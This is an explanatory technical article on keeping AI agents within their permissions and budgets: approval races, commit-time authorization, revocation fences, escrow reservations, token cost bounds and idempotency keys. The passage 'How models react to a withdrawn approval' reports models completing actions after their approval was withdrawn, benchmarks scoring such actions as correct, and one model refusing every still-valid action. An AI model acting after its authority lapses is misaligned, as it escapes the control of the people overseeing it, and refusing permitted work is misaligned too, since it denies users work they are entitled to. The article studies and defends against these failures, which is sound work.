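Even with the defences in place, the gaps are 80 to 130 times as long as the one-millisecond openings that Kettle could hit from another continent. The comparison is a little unfair because Kettle controlled the timing by sending all the competing requests, while an attacker usually has to guess when someone else's agent will act.

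### Sending the condition with the action

Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers let an agent attach a condition to a click, such as the button's identity and position. The browser would test the condition and perform the click as one step, or report that the page had changed. This would close the gap for layout changes, but no browser offers it as a general feature.

The seller has to check the price limit when it accepts the order. An agent could send "buy this ticket for at most $600", and the seller's server would compare that limit with the price at the moment of sale. Stock traders already do this with limit orders, which set the highest price a broker may pay. The agent can then take as long as it likes to think, because the server will refuse the order if the price has risen above the limit.

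The same method doesn't protect the $100 website budget, because no seller knows what the agents are paying other sellers. The buyer's software has to reserve the money in its own records before the order goes out.

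## Permissions and approvals that change before the action

Suppose a manager has to approve each purchase for the website, and approves subagent B's order for a $20 set of photographs. B still has to fill in the order, and three things can go wrong before it pays. The manager may withdraw the approval. The approval may remain in place after a fact it was based on has changed, for example if the photo library's license now forbids commercial use. Or B may order a different set of photographs from the one the manager approved.

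A race occurs when an approval is withdrawn or a fact changes between the check and the payment. Ordering the wrong photographs is a different problem, because it can happen with one agent and no delay. An atomic check helps with it only if the check also compares the order with what the manager approved.

### Seventeen faults in agent products

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro reviewed security advisories, the notices that vendors publish about flaws, to find out which of these failures occur in real software. Seventeen advisories about fixed flaws met selection rules set before the reading began. They concern the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In twelve, the approval never covered what the product did. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it.

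| What the user approved | What the product did | Change in between? |
|---|---|---|
| Running a script | Ran the script after someone had rewritten it | Yes |
| An action waiting in a queue | Carried it out after the policy had become stricter | Yes |
| A plugin at one exact version | Used the latest code from a branch with the same name | No |
| A command shown on screen | Ran it with arguments the screen left out | No |
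| A file transfer on one machine | Made the transfer on another machine | No |

The vendors filed four of the five under the standard category for TOCTOU faults, but didn't file any of the twelve there. Of the five, the case with the stricter policy is the closest to a withdrawn approval. A clearer example is Jenkins, a program that automates software builds. In 2024, it could rerun a script after an administrator had revoked the script's approval.

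Fixing only the races would have left most of these faults in place. The twelve-to-five split is not an estimate of how common each failure is, because thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw and faults that nobody found or published are missing.

The design of some frameworks leaves the same gap. LangChain's approval step matches each decision to a waiting tool call by its position in a list, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval or outside facts when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties a decision to a fingerprint of the call's arguments, which would catch B ordering the wrong photographs but not a change to the license.

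### Five conditions for one action

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. An effect may go ahead only if, at its commit point, there is at least one complete and current justification for that exact effect. A justification has five parts:

| Part | What must be true | In the photograph order |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Somebody with the right to approve this effect has done so, and the approval still stands | The manager hasn't withdrawn the approval |
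| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The license still allows commercial use |
| Dependencies | Any steps that had to come first are finished | The lawyer has finished reading the license |
| Binding | The request matches what the grant allows | The order names the same photographs, seller and price |
| Eligibility | The work that led to the request is still live | The lead agent hasn't cancelled B's task |

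A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility if an action has none, but it must always require a grant and a binding.

All five parts must belong to the same justification. If J stands for a justification and k for a condition, the rule is

∃J ∀k: J satisfies k,

meaning that some single justification satisfies every condition. A program that ticks off the conditions separately tests something weaker,

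∀k ∃J: J satisfies k,

meaning that each condition is satisfied by some justification, possibly a different one each time.

A support ticket shows the difference. Approval 3 allows a change to the ticket while the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits it, creating version 8. A reviewer gives approval 4 for version 8 and later withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

| | Does the approval still stand? | Is its ticket version current? |
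|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it was for version 8 |

A program that checks for a live approval finds approval 3. If it then checks whether the current version has a record, it finds the one that came with approval 4. Both facts are genuine and up to date, but no live approval allows the change to version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake "pooling".

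The remedy is to label every part with the identifier of the justification it was issued for, so that the check can reject parts pooled from different justifications. A computer-checked proof shows that, if the policy requires a premise, any justification that passes this check contains a live approval given for the current ticket version. The proof assumes that the services issue these statements honestly and never reuse an identifier. A simpler design writes the ticket version into the approval itself, so there are no separate parts to pool. Pooling appeared only in cases built to demonstrate it and in none of the seventeen advisories, so for now it is a risk to design against, mainly in systems that gather facts from several services.

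B's order needs only one complete justification, so it can still go ahead if the manager withdraws approval but a second manager has separately approved the same purchase.

The rule depends on listing the right premises. If nobody lists the license, B will buy the photographs under the new terms. Listing too much causes needless refusals, as the version checks in Zheng and colleagues' tests did. Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests tied each approval to the ticket's version number, and the software refused some changes because somebody had edited a field the agent never read. In another case, all five tested models sent two approved changes in one message. The first change gave the ticket a new version, which invalidated the approval for the second, so the software refused it. That refusal is useful only if the reviewer did not mean to allow both changes.

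### Checking the approval as part of the write

Santos-Grueiro's prototype, CommitGate, collects signed statements from the services that own each fact and checks whether they contain a complete justification. The service that carries out the action then repeats the check in the same transaction as the write. This is enough if one database holds both the approval and the ticket.

If a separate service holds the approvals, the ticket service can't lock them. The approval service instead issues a permit, which works once, expires after a set time and specifies one exact effect. The ticket service uses up the permit in the same transaction that changes the ticket.

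In 300 runs, the approval changed while the ticket stayed the same. Every method gave the same result in all 15 runs of each case.

| Method | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Change made | Change made |
| Check the ticket's version only | Change made | Change made |
| Agent's program rechecks both services | Refused | Change made |
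| Recheck just before the write, not atomic | Refused | Change made |
| CommitGate with a permit | Refused | Refused |

All five methods allowed the change when nobody had withdrawn the approval, and also when a fresh approval had replaced the old one.

In every CommitGate run with a withdrawal, it came before the approval service issued the permit. A permit that has already gone out stays valid until it expires. If it lasts for a time τ, and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, the effect can happen as late as

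τ + 2ε

after the permit was issued, whatever the manager does in the meantime. In one scripted test, a permit issued at tick 10 of the clock and valid until tick 12 still worked after a withdrawal at tick 11.

A shorter permit lifetime makes withdrawn permission take effect sooner, but the permit may expire before the agent uses it. When sixteen workers shared one client program, the median delay between receiving and using a permit was 342 milliseconds, and almost none of the permits that lasted 100 milliseconds were used in time. Giving each worker its own client program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of the 100-millisecond permits then worked, provided the workers were changing different tickets. A model usually takes seconds to produce its next step, so the harness should request the permit only after the model has finished.

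CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the approval check compared with a direct check that had the same safeguards. The whole path through both services took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a model call. But CommitGate doesn't remove the conflict between agents trying to change the same thing. When sixteen workers held permits for one version of a ticket, the first change made the other fifteen permits unusable.

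Santos-Grueiro also tried CommitGate on coding tasks in OpenHands, where agents fixed bugs and published the result. After the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still published there in all 12 runs where the only check was of the code's version. With CommitGate they never did, as expected from its design. After the refusal, in 11 of 12 runs, they published to a test site for which they had a separate approval, as their instructions suggested.

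### How models react to a withdrawn approval

A system could instead rely on the model to stop once its permission no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks and two changes per task, such as a withdrawn approval or a new version of a record. The prompt told each model to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. In some runs the model was not told of the change, in some it received a notice, and in others it had a tool to look up the current status. The table shows the number of runs out of 36 in which the model finished the task without authorization.

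| Model | No sign | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's interface blocked many of its runs under a cybersecurity rule.

The "no sign" column is a weaker measure of the models' judgement than it appears, because in 22 of the 36 runs the model had no way to discover the change, so finishing the task automatically counted against it. In the other 14, a model could see the change by reading the record again, but the four models with complete results still finished the task without authorization in 8 to 13 of them.

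Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's remaining failures came from sending the final write together with an earlier step, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 12 and Qwen in none.

In a separate test, the software explicitly notified the models when a record was no longer valid. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only 4 of 215 such cases, but it also refused to act in all 54 cases where the record was still valid.

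Ordinary benchmarks may not detect when a model acts after its permission has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a withdrawable permission to three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and withdrew it just before the first change. Four of the models still made the change in every run. The official scoring program gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

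### When a withdrawal comes too late

No system can call back an effect that has passed its commit point. A good one can at least tell the manager whether the withdrawal came in time. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe a system called CapLease that does this by keeping a record of each approved action in one ledger. The record moves through three states:

Issued → Prepared → Committed.

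The software has to move the record to Prepared before it contacts the seller, and a withdrawal can succeed only while the record is still Issued. Both steps change the same record atomically, so one of them must come first. If the withdrawal comes first, the payment never starts. Once the record is Prepared, a withdrawal fails and the payment continues, even though the money may not have moved yet. In tests that ran this race 50 times for each of 282 actions, no withdrawn action went ahead. The ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

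CapLease was built mainly to stop an agent from using one approval twice. Suppose a user confirms a $500 transfer, the agent receives a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent asks again, receives a new token and sends another $500. The user approved only one transfer, but the single-use limit didn't block the second because it used a new token.

Agents from three model families proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs where the outcome of an action was left uncertain. The rate was 58% when the confirmation of success was lost. CapLease ties its record to the action and to the user's confirmation, so a second request leads back to the record that the first one used up. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary server with the same records and no special token did just as well. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the seller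 also has to recognize a repeated request, or the payment may still go through twice.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) adds a check of the exact request and the seller's current data just before the action takes effect. If the seller's system is separate, an approval can be withdrawn only until the software records the attempt as submitted. After that, the approval counts as used until the software learns what happened, so the agent can't get a replacement in the meantime.

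In 30 trials with the test version of the payment service Stripe, the researchers sent a confirmation and a cancellation of the same payment at the same time. The cancellation took effect every time, and nothing was charged. Stripe can evidently resolve such a race itself, though the trials never produced a case in which the confirmation went through. AID-Guard's strictest setting lowered the success rate on harmless tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points.

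### When a task has really stopped

It is harder to stop a whole task, because by then it may have started subagents, put messages in queues and scheduled later jobs. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a stop are not enough:

| Sign | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| A service acknowledges the request to cancel | Work already under way finishes anyway |
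| The agent's process exits | An order it left in a queue goes out |
| The agent's access token stops working | A company that had already accepted the order completes it |

In the protocols MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, cancellation is a request to stop work and doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang's procedure begins with a cut, a permanent record that the old permission has ended. The cut prevents anyone from creating new permissions from the old one, but it doesn't stop orders already waiting. So every service that can produce an effect also needs a fence, a rule that rejects anything arriving later under the old permission. The software then has to account for each order accepted before the fence and for each message between services. Otherwise two services could both report empty queues, one just before sending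 a message and the other just before receiving it.

They tested the parts separately with a worker program that had already scheduled an effect:

| What the software did | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancel only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancel and cut | 1 of 1 |
| Cancel, cut and fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that still had old data in memory. These were scripted runs on local software with no outside company involved, so they confirm the logic but not that a real payment service would work with it.

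The procedure ends in one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the old permission can't produce further effects, "not quiescent" means the software found something still active, and "indeterminate" means the check was inconclusive. A timeout never counts as success. If the font company offers no way to check or block late orders, the verdict stays indeterminate unless every order has to pass through a gateway where the buyer can put the fence.

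Quiescence applies to one permission at a time. A subagent that is also working under another manager's approval may continue, but only after the software explicitly switches the remaining work to that approval. Stopping work does not undo earlier actions, such as payments made before the fence. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached copy of a document can also remain after the permission to read the original has ended.

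### Permission changes that spread slowly

So far, each permission has been a single record, and changes to it have taken effect immediately. Large companies keep many copies of these records around the world to make checks fast, so a change takes time to reach them all. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019) describes the system that handles permissions for Google services such as Drive and YouTube. It stored more than two trillion access rules and answered millions of checks a second, over 95% of them within 10 milliseconds.

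A particular concern in "Zanzibar: Google's Consistent, Global Authorization System" is the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers, then asks Charlie to add something confidential. If the system checks Bob against an old copy of the list, he can read what Charlie added. A similar thing could happen with the website budget. A manager might revoke subagent B's permission to spend and then add $500 for the other agents. A check that combined the new budget with the old permissions would let B spend the extra money.

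Zanzibar prevents this with timestamps. When somebody changes a document, the service stores a token with the new version that records the time of the permission check. Later requests to read that version must use permissions at least as recent:

time of Bob's removal < time of the new text's token ≤ time of the permissions used.

Most reads of a document can use a nearby copy of the permissions if it is recent enough, but changes require a check against the latest permissions. An agent's purchase is more like a change than a read, so it needs the same check.

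Pang and colleagues say that even the stricter check need not be in the same transaction as the change it protects, so Alice could remove Charlie after his check and before his text is saved. That may be acceptable for a shared document, but a payment that must never go out after permission is withdrawn also needs a permit or a shared transaction.

Delays are longer on Google Cloud, where a change to an access policy typically takes 2 minutes to spread and can take 7 minutes or longer, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes and can take hours, and removals are generally slower than additions. A revoked role may keep working until the change spreads.

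Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured this delay for Google API keys for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and kept sending requests until they no longer succeeded. The last successful request came about 8 to 23 minutes after the deletion, with a median of around 16 minutes. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so a single rejected request doesn't prove that a key has stopped working. Two other kinds of Google credential stopped working after about a minute and about five seconds, which suggests that Google's size didn't make the long delay unavoidable. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

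If an agent starts a $20 cloud job every ten seconds and its revoked role keeps working for seven minutes, it can start 42 more jobs and spend $840. A company can prevent most of this spending by also recording the revocation in its own gateway, next to the budget, so that the gateway checks it before the next purchase. A hard cap on total spending also limits the loss, because it applies whether or not the agent's permission has expired.

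## Reserving budget before the action

A hard cap holds only if the software counts the money agents are about to spend as well as the money they have already spent. Reserving money before each payment does this, provided the reservation covers the most the payment could cost. Once the payment is over, the software settles it by replacing the reservation with the actual charge.

### Reserve, act, settle

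In pseudocode, with the totals in one shared database:

```
def buy(seller, item, max_cost):
    atomically:
        if settled + reserved + max_cost > cap:
            return "refused"
        reserved = reserved + max_cost
        r = save_reservation(item, max_cost)   # r is now open

    outcome, cost = pay(seller, item, at_most=max_cost)

    atomically, if r is still open:
        if outcome == "paid":
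            reserved = reserved - max_cost
            settled = settled + cost
            close(r)
        if outcome == "not paid":
            reserved = reserved - max_cost
            close(r)
```

The check and the deduction have to be a single atomic step. In PostgreSQL, the conditional update can do this with one extra column, in the same transaction that saves the reservation:

```sql
UPDATE budget SET reserved = reserved + 20
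WHERE id = 1 AND settled + reserved + 20 <= 100;
```

The slow step, the payment, runs outside the atomic blocks, as in Khan's locked counter. If no reply arrives and the outcome is unknown, the code leaves the reservation open and the money stays set aside. The code must also close each reservation only once. If it settled agent A's purchase twice, it would subtract $20 from `reserved` twice, and the second subtraction would remove money set aside for another agent's purchase.

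With $70 already spent on the website, the three $20 purchases now go like this:

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Money actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $70 | $0 | $70 |
| A asks for $20, and 70 + 0 + 20 = 90, so the software reserves it | $70 | $20 | $70 |
| B asks for $20, but 70 + 20 + 20 = 110, so the software refuses | $70 | $20 | $70 |
| C asks for $20, and the software refuses for the same reason | $70 | $20 | $70 |
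| The font company charges A's $20 | $70 | $20 | $90 |
| A settles | $90 | $0 | $90 |

A gets the font license, B doesn't get the photographs, and C doesn't get the domain name. If B had asked first, it would have bought the photographs instead. The algorithm enforces the cap but has no information about which purchase matters most.

### Why spending stays under the cap

Let B be the cap, S the settled total and R the sum of all open reservations. The invariant is

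S + R ≤ B.

It holds at the start if S is no more than B and there are no reservations. After that, only three steps change the totals:

- Reserving an amount m raises R by m, and the code allows this only if S + R + m ≤ B.
- Settling a purchase that cost c lowers R by m and raises S by c. The sum changes by c − m, which is zero or negative if c ≤ m.
- Releasing a reservation lowers R by m.

Because each step is atomic, the invariant holds after every one of them.

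The money actually spent, T, can be higher than S for a while, since a seller may charge the card before the software settles. But every such charge belongs to an open reservation and is no larger than that reservation, so

S ≤ T ≤ S + R ≤ B.

The proof needs every payment to have a reservation, and it needs the software to release a reservation only when the payment can no longer happen. It also needs c ≤ m, meaning that no purchase costs more than the amount set aside for it. If purchases can cost up to d more than their reservations, and n of them are open when the software makes its last reservation, then spending can reach

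B + nd.

With ten open purchases and an unexpected $2 of tax on each, the agents could exceed the cap by $20.

### O'Neil's escrow method

The idea predates AI agents. Databases usually protected a balance by locking it until the transaction finished, so other transactions had to wait even when the balance could cover them all. In 1986, O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* proposed that a transaction instead set aside the quantity it might need and leave the rest available. The database returns any unused quantity when the transaction commits, or all of it if the transaction aborts. O'Neil compares this to an advance on travel expenses, and took the name "escrow" from the banking practice of holding part of a balance for a particular purpose.

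Two earlier methods solved part of this problem. IBM's Fast Path checked a quantity while a transaction ran and again at the end, so a transaction could do all its work and still fail. A method by Reuter tracked the lowest and highest values the quantity might reach, which let the database guarantee that a successful request would not fail later. O'Neil added a way to recover these guarantees after a crash, so that transactions could safely stay open for a long time.

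O'Neil's worked example begins with 100 units in a warehouse:

| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Transaction 1 sets aside 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Transaction 2 asks for 50 and wants at least 20 left over, but the database refuses | 50 | 100 |
| Transaction 2 sets aside 20 and wants at least 30 left over | 30 | 100 |
| Transaction 1 asks for 20 more, but the database refuses | 30 | 100 |
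| Transaction 3 prepares to add 30 | 30 | 130 |
| Transaction 1 commits | 30 | 80 |
| Transaction 2 aborts | 50 | 80 |
| Transaction 3 commits | 80 | 80 |

Transaction 1's second request would have left 10 units in the worst case, which would have broken the promise to transaction 2. The 30 units from transaction 3 don't raise the lowest possible stock until that transaction commits. By the same logic, agents shouldn't spend a refund that a seller has promised but not yet paid.

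Escrow allows more concurrency than a lock because a buyer only needs to know that enough money will remain if every pending purchase goes through, not the exact balance. Subtraction gives the same result in any order, so pending purchases can also finish or fail in any order. Suppose 50 agents share $1,000 and each makes one $20 purchase that takes a second. If each agent locks the balance for its whole purchase, the last one finishes after 50 seconds. With reservations, all 50 can pay at the same time and finish in about one second. If a manager takes ten minutes to approve each purchase, the work would take more than eight hours with the lock. O'Neil named human interaction in the middle of a transaction as one of the method's uses. MasuGate's reservation mode applies the same idea to approvals.

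Card pre-authorization works similarly. When a guest checks in, a hotel might ask the card issuer to hold $300. The guest's available credit falls by $300 although no money has moved. At checkout the hotel charges the actual bill, say $240, and the issuer frees the rest. Some merchants can charge more than they first authorized, as when a restaurant adds a tip, but an agent should not be able to spend more than it reserved.

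Reuter's range of values also helps with refusals. When B asks for $20 in the website example, total spending will end up at either $70 or $90, depending on whether A's purchase succeeds. The software can therefore give three answers:

- If settled + reserved + price ≤ cap, the agent may buy.
- If settled + price > cap, the purchase can't fit, whatever happens to the open reservations.
- Otherwise, the agent can wait for another purchase to settle.

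B would wait, and the software would refuse its request once A's purchase had settled at $90. If the font company declined A's card, B could buy its photographs. An agent shouldn't wait while holding a reservation that others need, because two agents could then each wait for money the other has reserved.

### A check that holds no money

Some systems check whether a purchase would fit the budget without setting any money aside. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software that starts agents and carries out their actions) that offers both this kind of preflight check and a durable reservation. Because the preflight check holds no quota, agents A, B and C could all pass it with $30 left and then spend $60 in total. The check is still useful for rejecting a $50 purchase before an agent spends time on it.

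"Durable" means the runtime saves the reservation in its database before the action begins. Suppose the website software kept its reservations only in memory and crashed just after the font company charged A. It would restart with $70 settled and nothing reserved, approve B's purchase, and bring real spending to $110. With a saved reservation, it would restart with $20 still set aside and refuse B.

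In Agent libOS, one database transaction rechecks the agent's permission, reserves the budget and records the intended action. Just before contacting the outside service, the runtime checks the permission again. It then settles according to what happened:

| Outcome | What happens to the reservation |
|---|---|
| The action certainly never started | The runtime releases it |
| The action ran and the usage is known | The runtime charges the observed usage |
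| The action may have run and no better measurement exists | The runtime charges the full reservation |

Charging the full amount when the outcome is uncertain can waste budget, but it can't push spending over the cap. If the runtime fails while settling, it doesn't undo the purchase, and the reservation stays in the database until recovery resolves it.

Agent libOS also applies every charge to the agent's parent and to each agent above that. A subagent with a $25 allowance therefore can't reserve $20 unless the lead agent's budget also has at least $20 left.

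For a model call, the runtime reserves one call and a maximum number of tokens, so these budgets don't cap dollars directly. Zhang notes that one call can include several attempts to reach the provider, so the counters may not match the number of requests or the bill. To cap dollars, a developer would have to reserve enough for every attempt the provider might charge for.

### Estimating the cost of a model call

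The maximum cost of an ordinary purchase is easy to set if the seller accepts an order for "at most $20". A model call has no fixed price, but the software can work out an upper bound:

maximum cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output limit × output price).

Khan proves a cap for this kind of reservation, assuming that the input estimate is high enough, the provider respects the output limit and reports usage correctly, and prices stay the same.

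Even the input is hard to price, because each provider divides text into tokens in its own way and may add text to the request. Khan's static estimator works from the length of the request in bytes. For Anthropic's models it doubles the result, since in the worst case tested, which involved nested descriptions of tools, Anthropic counted 1.88 times as many tokens as the plain estimate. Khan compared this with two alternatives:

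| Estimator | Reservation as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Static, from length in bytes | 6.20 on average, 2.51 at the median | Negligible |
| Adaptive version | 2.11 at the median | Negligible |
| Exact count from the tokenizer | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.94 to 1.75 seconds |

The static figures cover 5,190 calls. A minority of these calls reserved many times what they cost, which pulls the average far above the median. Khan calculates that 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would reserve about $3,000 for $500 of work. That overstates the problem for most developers, because the software releases each reservation after its call, so the full $3,000 is never reserved at once.

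The adaptive estimator looks like the better default, though the evidence for its safety is thin. It never estimated too low on 100 prompts, but an estimator that failed on 1% of prompts would still have about a 37% chance of passing that test. The tokenizer's figure probably doesn't apply to all work, because an exact count of the input can't predict the length of the answer. The reservation can be that close to the cost only if the output is a small part of the price or its length hardly varies. The delay matters for long tasks, since it would add one and a half to three minutes to a hundred calls in a row.

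Prices can also change with the size of the request. OpenAI's price page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's input at $10 per million tokens and its output at $50. If a prompt has more than 272,000 input tokens, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half for the whole request. Software that estimates 271,000 tokens would reserve $2.71 for the input, but if the prompt actually has 273,000, the input costs $5.46.

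### Hidden reasoning tokens

Before answering, reasoning models generate text that the user may never see. Khan leaves these models out of the proof on the grounds that providers bill for the hidden tokens but don't count them toward the output limit. The hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, so a call could cost far more than its reservation.

The providers' current documentation contradicts part of this. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, states that `max_output_tokens` limits the combined total of reasoning, visible text and formatting tokens. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes `max_tokens` as a hard cap on thinking and response combined. Google's Gemini appears to work the same way. In the forum post *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, NeonByteNomad showed a Gemini 2.5 Pro call that used 65,535 tokens for thinking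 and stopped at its limit without an answer. The formula for the maximum cost should therefore hold for a single request to these models if the software reserves the whole output limit at the full output price.

Other settings cannot safely replace that limit. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the older `budget_tokens` setting "a target rather than a strict cap", although Khan describes it as an enforced cap on thinking. The newer effort settings only guide how much a model thinks.

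The hard limit also applies to each request, not the whole task. An agent makes a new request after each round of tool results, so with a `max_tokens` of 4,096, a task with 30 requests could generate 122,880 tokens. The harness therefore has to make a new reservation before every request or set aside enough for the longest loop it allows. OpenAI's pro mode does more work to produce one answer and bills for all of it, so a developer should test whether the output limit covers that work before using that limit in a reservation.

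### When the bill doesn't match the limit

A provider can stop a model at the right point and still charge for too many tokens. Ben_B and dogleg reported that this happened to them in a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-5.6*. Ben_B asked the model for one chess move with an output limit of 128,000 tokens. The answer was four characters long, and the response listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens in total. At $15 per million tokens, reserving budget for the full limit would have set aside $1.92, but the charge was about $7.00.

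In one of dogleg's tests, the model stopped at exactly its limit of 16,384 reasoning tokens, yet the response reported 273,250 output tokens. This is good evidence that the limit was enforced but the tokens were miscounted. Ben_B's billing page matched the inflated counts, showing a charge of about $320 for output that should have cost roughly $36. Both users thought the system was re-adding the running total of reasoning tokens after each block of reasoning. OpenAI staff asked for details and passed the case to a specialist team.

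Software can at least detect a reported cost that is higher than the reservation. It should record the full charge, even if this takes the total over the cap, and make no new reservations until somebody has looked into it. A report that is too low is more dangerous because the software returns money that the provider has already charged. Khan cites four reports of missing or wrong usage figures in the framework Pydantic AI, and simulated the effect in 1,000 sessions for each level of under-reporting:

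| Reported usage | Sessions over the cap | Mean spending above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0% |
| Half of the true amount | 666 | 13.9% |
| A fifth | 1,000 | 137.9% |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 354.4% |

When the provider reported a fifth of the true usage, checking the real bill after every three calls cut the mean overrun to 22.9%. Few developers could check that often, since billing data can arrive a day late. A simpler protection is to never return the unused part of a reservation to the budget. The cap then holds even if the usage reports are wrong, as long as the reservations were large enough. However, this leaves agents with much less of their budget to use.

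### What caution costs

Khan tested the static estimator in Rig, a Rust framework for agents, on 40 tasks with a budget of $0.05. The software completed 22 tasks for $0.0404 and refused the other 18, leaving $0.0096. That would have paid for five more tasks at the average cost of about $0.0018. But the software reserved 5.64 times the actual cost on average, and a reservation of roughly $0.0104 exceeded the remaining budget.

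When calls run one at a time, the money left unused is always less than one reservation, however large the budget. The waste can be much greater when they run at once. Take 100 subagents that share $100 and start at the same moment. Each makes one call to GPT-6 Astra with 20,000 input tokens and, as it turns out, 4,000 output tokens. At $0.20 for the input and $0.20 for the output, each call costs $0.40, so all 100 together cost $40. The software doesn't know that beforehand and has to reserve for the output limit:

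| Output limit (tokens) | Reservation per call | Calls allowed at the start | Rounds needed if the other calls wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000, the model's maximum | $6.60 | 15 | 9 |
| 25,000 | $1.45 | 68 | 2 |
| 8,000 | $0.60 | 100 | 1 |

With the maximum limit, software that refuses calls instead of making them wait turns away 85 calls and leaves $94 of the budget unspent. If those calls wait, all 100 finish for the same $40, but in nine rounds, because each finished call frees most of its reservation for later calls.

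A lower output limit avoids most of the waiting, but it may cut off a call that needs more tokens to reason. OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first, and warns that a model can reach its limit before it writes any visible answer. A call that reached an 8,000-token limit this way would cost $0.60 and return no answer. The developer can lower the limit safely only after measuring how many tokens that kind of task normally uses.

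## Retries, duplicate actions and undoing

Suppose agent A has reserved $20, sends its order to the font company, and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The reservation keeps other agents from spending the money, but A still has to decide whether to order again. There are three possibilities:

- The order got lost on the way, and the company never charged the card.
- The company charged the card, but its reply got lost.
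- The order is still on its way, and the company will charge the card later.

A's software gets the same timeout in each case. If A orders again, it pays twice in the second and third cases, which brings total spending from $70 to $110. If A gives up, the website has no font license in the first case. An error message from the server can be just as ambiguous, because a server can fail after making the charge.

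### Delivery guarantees

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* distinguishes three guarantees:

| Guarantee | What the client does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At most once | Sends the request once and never repeats it | The action may never happen |
| At least once | Repeats the request until it gets a confirmation | The action may happen several times |
| Exactly once | Needs more than a rule about when to repeat | Neither, if the guarantee holds |

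Running a step at least once or at most once is fairly easy to guarantee, but running it exactly once is harder. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* covers software that saves a program's progress so that it can resume after a crash. By default, the software runs each step at least once. A stricter setting runs a step at most once per attempt, so a retry rule can still run it again. For a card charge, AWS recommends the stricter setting with retries turned off. AWS states in a warning that the step then runs exactly once, but that is too strong, since a crash just before the charge would leave the bill unpaid.

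### How an idempotency key works

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a ticket "closed" is idempotent, while charging a card is not. An idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request, lets a service recognize repeats and execute the request at most once. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a payment works roughly like this:

1. The buyer's software generates a random key and sends it with the payment.
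2. Stripe makes the charge and saves its response under that key.
3. If the response gets lost, the software sends the same payment with the same key.
4. Stripe finds the key and returns the saved response without charging again.

If a repeated request uses the same key but changes the amount or other details, Stripe returns an error. This is useful with agents because a model may not write the same request twice. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier state can produce a subtly different request. The agent can still cause a second charge if it responds to the error by retrying with a new key.

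In version 1 of Stripe's API, the saved response can be a server error, and every retry with the same idempotency key then returns that error. The key still prevents a second charge, but retrying with it won't complete a failed payment. On a retry, version 2 tries to complete the failed work instead.

Keys can also expire. Version 1 of Stripe's API may delete them once they are 24 hours old, Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* sets a limit of 30 minutes, and Amazon Pay keeps them indefinitely. After a key expires, the service treats a repeated request as a new purchase, so an agent that resumes yesterday's job could pay twice even if it reuses the original key.

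An idempotency key that changes between attempts doesn't prevent duplicate actions. AWS describes an easy way to make this mistake. After a crash, its software reruns the program from the beginning and reuses the results of saved steps. If the program generates the key outside a saved step, the rerun produces a new key, and the payment service makes a second charge.

The reservation's identifier would make a good key. The software saves it before contacting the seller and reuses it on every retry, but a second intentional purchase of the same item gets a new one. All attempts with one key can also share one reservation, because at most one of them can charge the card. Without a key, the retry would need a separate $20 reservation, but only $10 of the budget is left.

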